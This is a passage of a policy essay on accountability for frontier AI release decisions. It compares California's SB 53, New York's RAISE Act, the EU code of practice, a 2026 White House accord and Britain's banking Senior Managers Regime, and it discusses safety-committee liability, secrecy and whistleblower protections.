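The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to release a model or to use one extensively inside the company, and what internal governance makes sure these reviews happen. A developer can do this without saying which person or committee decides.

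The law may discourage companies from stating who makes the final decision. A developer can be fined for not following its own framework, so if the framework gives that decision to the head of safety, the developer violates it whenever somebody else decides. A promise to "review the evidence carefully" is much harder to violate. Legislators could fix this by requiring each framework to name the office that makes the decision and the office that can reverse it.

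The fines are also small. One of the amendments that weakened the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. If a hypothetical launch earned a company $50 million a week, the maximum fine for one violation would equal less than four hours of revenue. The embarrassment of being sued by the state would probably bother the company more than the fine.

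New York's legislature went slightly further in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for complying with their safety protocols. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the Act much closer to California's law. Even the original clause would only have identified someone to answer questions, because the fines fell on the company.

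*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, singled out Illinois' audits among the state laws. These audits could make vague frameworks more of a problem for the companies that write them, because an auditor can compare what a company did with what it promised. If nobody has written down who may waive a safety test, a competent auditor should point that out.

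The European code is the most specific. It divides responsibility for the most serious risks, which it calls systemic, into four jobs. Someone, such as the head of research or product, must be responsible for managing the risks. A senior manager, such as a chief risk officer, must support and monitor that work, and may not also run research or product development. A committee of the board or a similar body oversees both, and an internal auditor or outside assessor checks whether the system works. An executive who wants a launch can therefore be responsible for managing its risks, but can't be the only person checking them.

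Developers choose whether to sign the code, and Meta refused. Those that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company as large as Google, that is a far more serious threat than California's $1 million fine. But the company pays the fine, and a manager who expects to leave before then may not care very much.

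### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. It is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. Each also agreed to choose an independent board committee to receive reports and "ensure any issues identified are remediated" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

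The accord makes a committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed, but it doesn't specify who should chair the committee or give it the right to stop a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord also doesn't set a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could hire very different auditors and both claim to comply.

The timetable is a further weakness. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Their board committees only have to aim to meet by 31 January 2027. Unless a committee meets early, managers will probably choose the auditor who is supposed to check them. Since 2002, American law has avoided this problem in accounting by requiring a listed company's audit committee to hire the auditor. A safety committee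 that first meets in January could still ask to approve the choice, or to replace the auditor after a year.

It isn't obvious which committee OpenAI will use. Its Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, belongs to the Foundation's board, while the accord's commitments are about the company that trains the models. OpenAI could give the work to that committee, which has the experience and the legal power to halt a release. If it instead created a second committee on the company's board, managers might be able to choose which one to tell first.

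The accord may matter most at Meta and xAI, where a founder has control. It would give some directors regular reports from someone outside management, although the founder could still replace those directors. Crowell & Moring pointed out that the accord does not call for immediate legislation and only suggests that writing its steps into law may make sense in time. Congress is considering a bill with similar requirements, the FRONTIER Act. Without a law, the main legal risk for a company that ignores the accord is a lawsuit for falsely claiming to comply.

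### Britain's rules for senior bankers

Britain makes individual bankers responsible for particular parts of a bank. In 2013, after the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016, is meant to make both excuses harder to use.

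A person needs the regulators' approval before taking certain senior jobs, including chief executive, chief risk officer, chair of the board, and chair of the board's risk or audit committee. Outside directors who don't chair anything usually don't need approval. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what he or she personally answers for. The bank must also keep a map showing how the statements fit together, so that someone is responsible for every important task.

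If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can look up who was responsible for that area. They can then act against that person if he or she didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in the position. Parliament at first put the burden on managers to prove that they had acted reasonably. The government dropped this in 2016, before it took effect, so regulators now have to prove that a manager didn't.

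One banking case is fairly similar to the release of an AI model. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which immediately failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had relied too much on the main supplier's assurances and had not taken reasonable steps to check that it was ready. An executive who approved an AI model because the product team said it felt ready could face the same complaint.

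Evidence of the regime's effects is fairly limited. One of the two regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority, reported in 2020 that about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed saw a positive effect on individual behaviour, but firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. There have been few fines, which could mean that managers are behaving better or that cases are too hard to prove. Prosecutors don't seem to have used a related criminal offence, which carries up to seven years in prison for a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail. In 2025 the government and regulators proposed simplifying the regime, partly because approvals were slow and expensive.

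AI companies would be harder to regulate in this way. Banks must follow thousands of detailed rules, so a regulator can often identify a violation and ask who was responsible. There is much less agreement about how to test a frontier model, and a chair could plausibly defend almost any choice. A regulator would also need enough expertise to judge the few people who are qualified to chair a safety committee, many of whom know each other.

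The statement of responsibilities would still be useful without any fines. A single page could list who decides on a release, who can stop it, who can waive a test, and who takes over when any of them is away. It would take almost no effort to write, and would have settled several uncertainties about who decides at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Does personal liability scare off good chairs?

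An independent chair might earn a few hundred thousand dollars a year to oversee a product that could cause billions of dollars of damage. Sensible people may refuse the job if they could lose their house over one mistake. Those who accept might block every model they have doubts about, because victims can sue over a harmful release but hardly anyone can sue over the delay of a useful one.

In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union personally liable for approving a sale too hastily. Directors were alarmed, and their insurance became more expensive. The next year the state let companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. The change shows that legislators took seriously the fear that liability would deter good directors, but not how many would have declined to serve.

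There is better evidence that liability makes people careful. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. New laws had protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so bankers who married after the change had less to lose if their bank failed. Banks run by these men borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The economists found no sign that lower liability increased investment in the bankers' counties, so the extra risk seems to have brought little public benefit.

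Some extra caution in a safety chair is probably desirable, since the chief executive usually has reasons to lean the other way. A bigger worry is that a chair might avoid learning about problems. If the law punishes only people who ignored a warning, a chair can best avoid punishment by receiving no warnings. The British approach handles this better because it holds people responsible for what they should reasonably have done in their area, including what they should have checked.

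A reasonable compromise would be to penalise a chair for hiding evidence, lying to a regulator or making no serious effort to review a model, but not for an honest and informed decision that turns out badly. The company could insure the chair against lawsuits over such decisions. This wouldn't satisfy people who want someone punished for every disaster, but it would keep the job attractive to people with money or a reputation to lose.

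### Secrecy and publication

Safety committees have good reasons to meet in private. A researcher who would call a colleague's test worthless in private may not do so in a published transcript. The committee's papers can also show rivals what a company is about to launch, or show criminals which safeguards are weak.

Outsiders can't judge a veto that the company keeps secret. Kolter has testified that his committee formally asked for two delays, but the public can't tell whether those requests were brave, needless or trivial. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires it to publish so little. Secrecy also hurts a good committee, because it can't use its record to answer people who call it a rubber stamp.

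The US Federal Reserve provides some evidence on how publishing transcripts affects a committee's discussions. Until 1993 most members of its interest-rate committee didn't know that the staff had kept transcripts of their meetings. The Fed then decided to publish them with a five-year delay. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to compare what members said before and after the change. Less experienced members came better prepared and referred to more data, but they took less part in open debate and conformed more. The economists concluded that the benefits of better preparation probably outweighed the loss of candour.

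A five-year delay in publication would be too long for an AI company, because the model would be obsolete and the chair might have left. A company could instead publish in stages. On the day of a release, it could say that the committee had reviewed the model, when the evidence arrived and how many members voted each way. Ninety days later, it could publish the main reasons, any conditions and any waivers. It could publish the detailed minutes after several years. If the committee blocked a model, the company might have to delay publication until it had fixed the fault or dropped the project.

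California's SB 53 has a sensible rule for redacting the safety documents that companies must publish. A developer may remove trade secrets or information that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. The same rule could apply to committee decisions. An attorney general investigating an accident could then read what the committee had known.

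Members who disagree should also be able to put their reasons in the minutes. At Blue Bell, the lack of any record of food-safety discussions helped the shareholder's case. In 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' rights to inspect company records, mostly to formal ones such as minutes and board papers, so the content of the minutes now matters even more. Lawyers may remove anything interesting, or nervous members may object to every launch in case it goes wrong. Asking dissenters to say what evidence would change their minds would make token objections harder.

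Finally, a committee needs reports that managers haven't filtered. SB 53 requires large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously and to give those who do monthly updates on the investigation. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with anyone accused of wrongdoing in them. If a protected employee shows that reporting contributed to their being punished, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

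These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, and an engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on older whistleblower law. Three months is also a long wait when a company might release a model next week, so urgent reports should go to the safety chair within a day or two.

Kolter should see OpenAI researchers' reports even though he isn't a director of the company that employs them, since OpenAI's commitments to California and Delaware entitle the committee's chair to any safety information that the company's directors receive. But because he isn't a director, it is unclear whether the law would protect a researcher who emailed him directly. The law protects staff who go to a government authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate.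 OpenAI could solve this problem with a written promise not to punish anyone for contacting him.

Even strong rules don't stop powerful people from trying to find out who complained. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to identify who had written an anonymous letter about an executive he had hired. British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, and he kept his job. A safety chair should therefore control the reporting system, and a contractor that managers can't instruct should hold the names of the people who use it.
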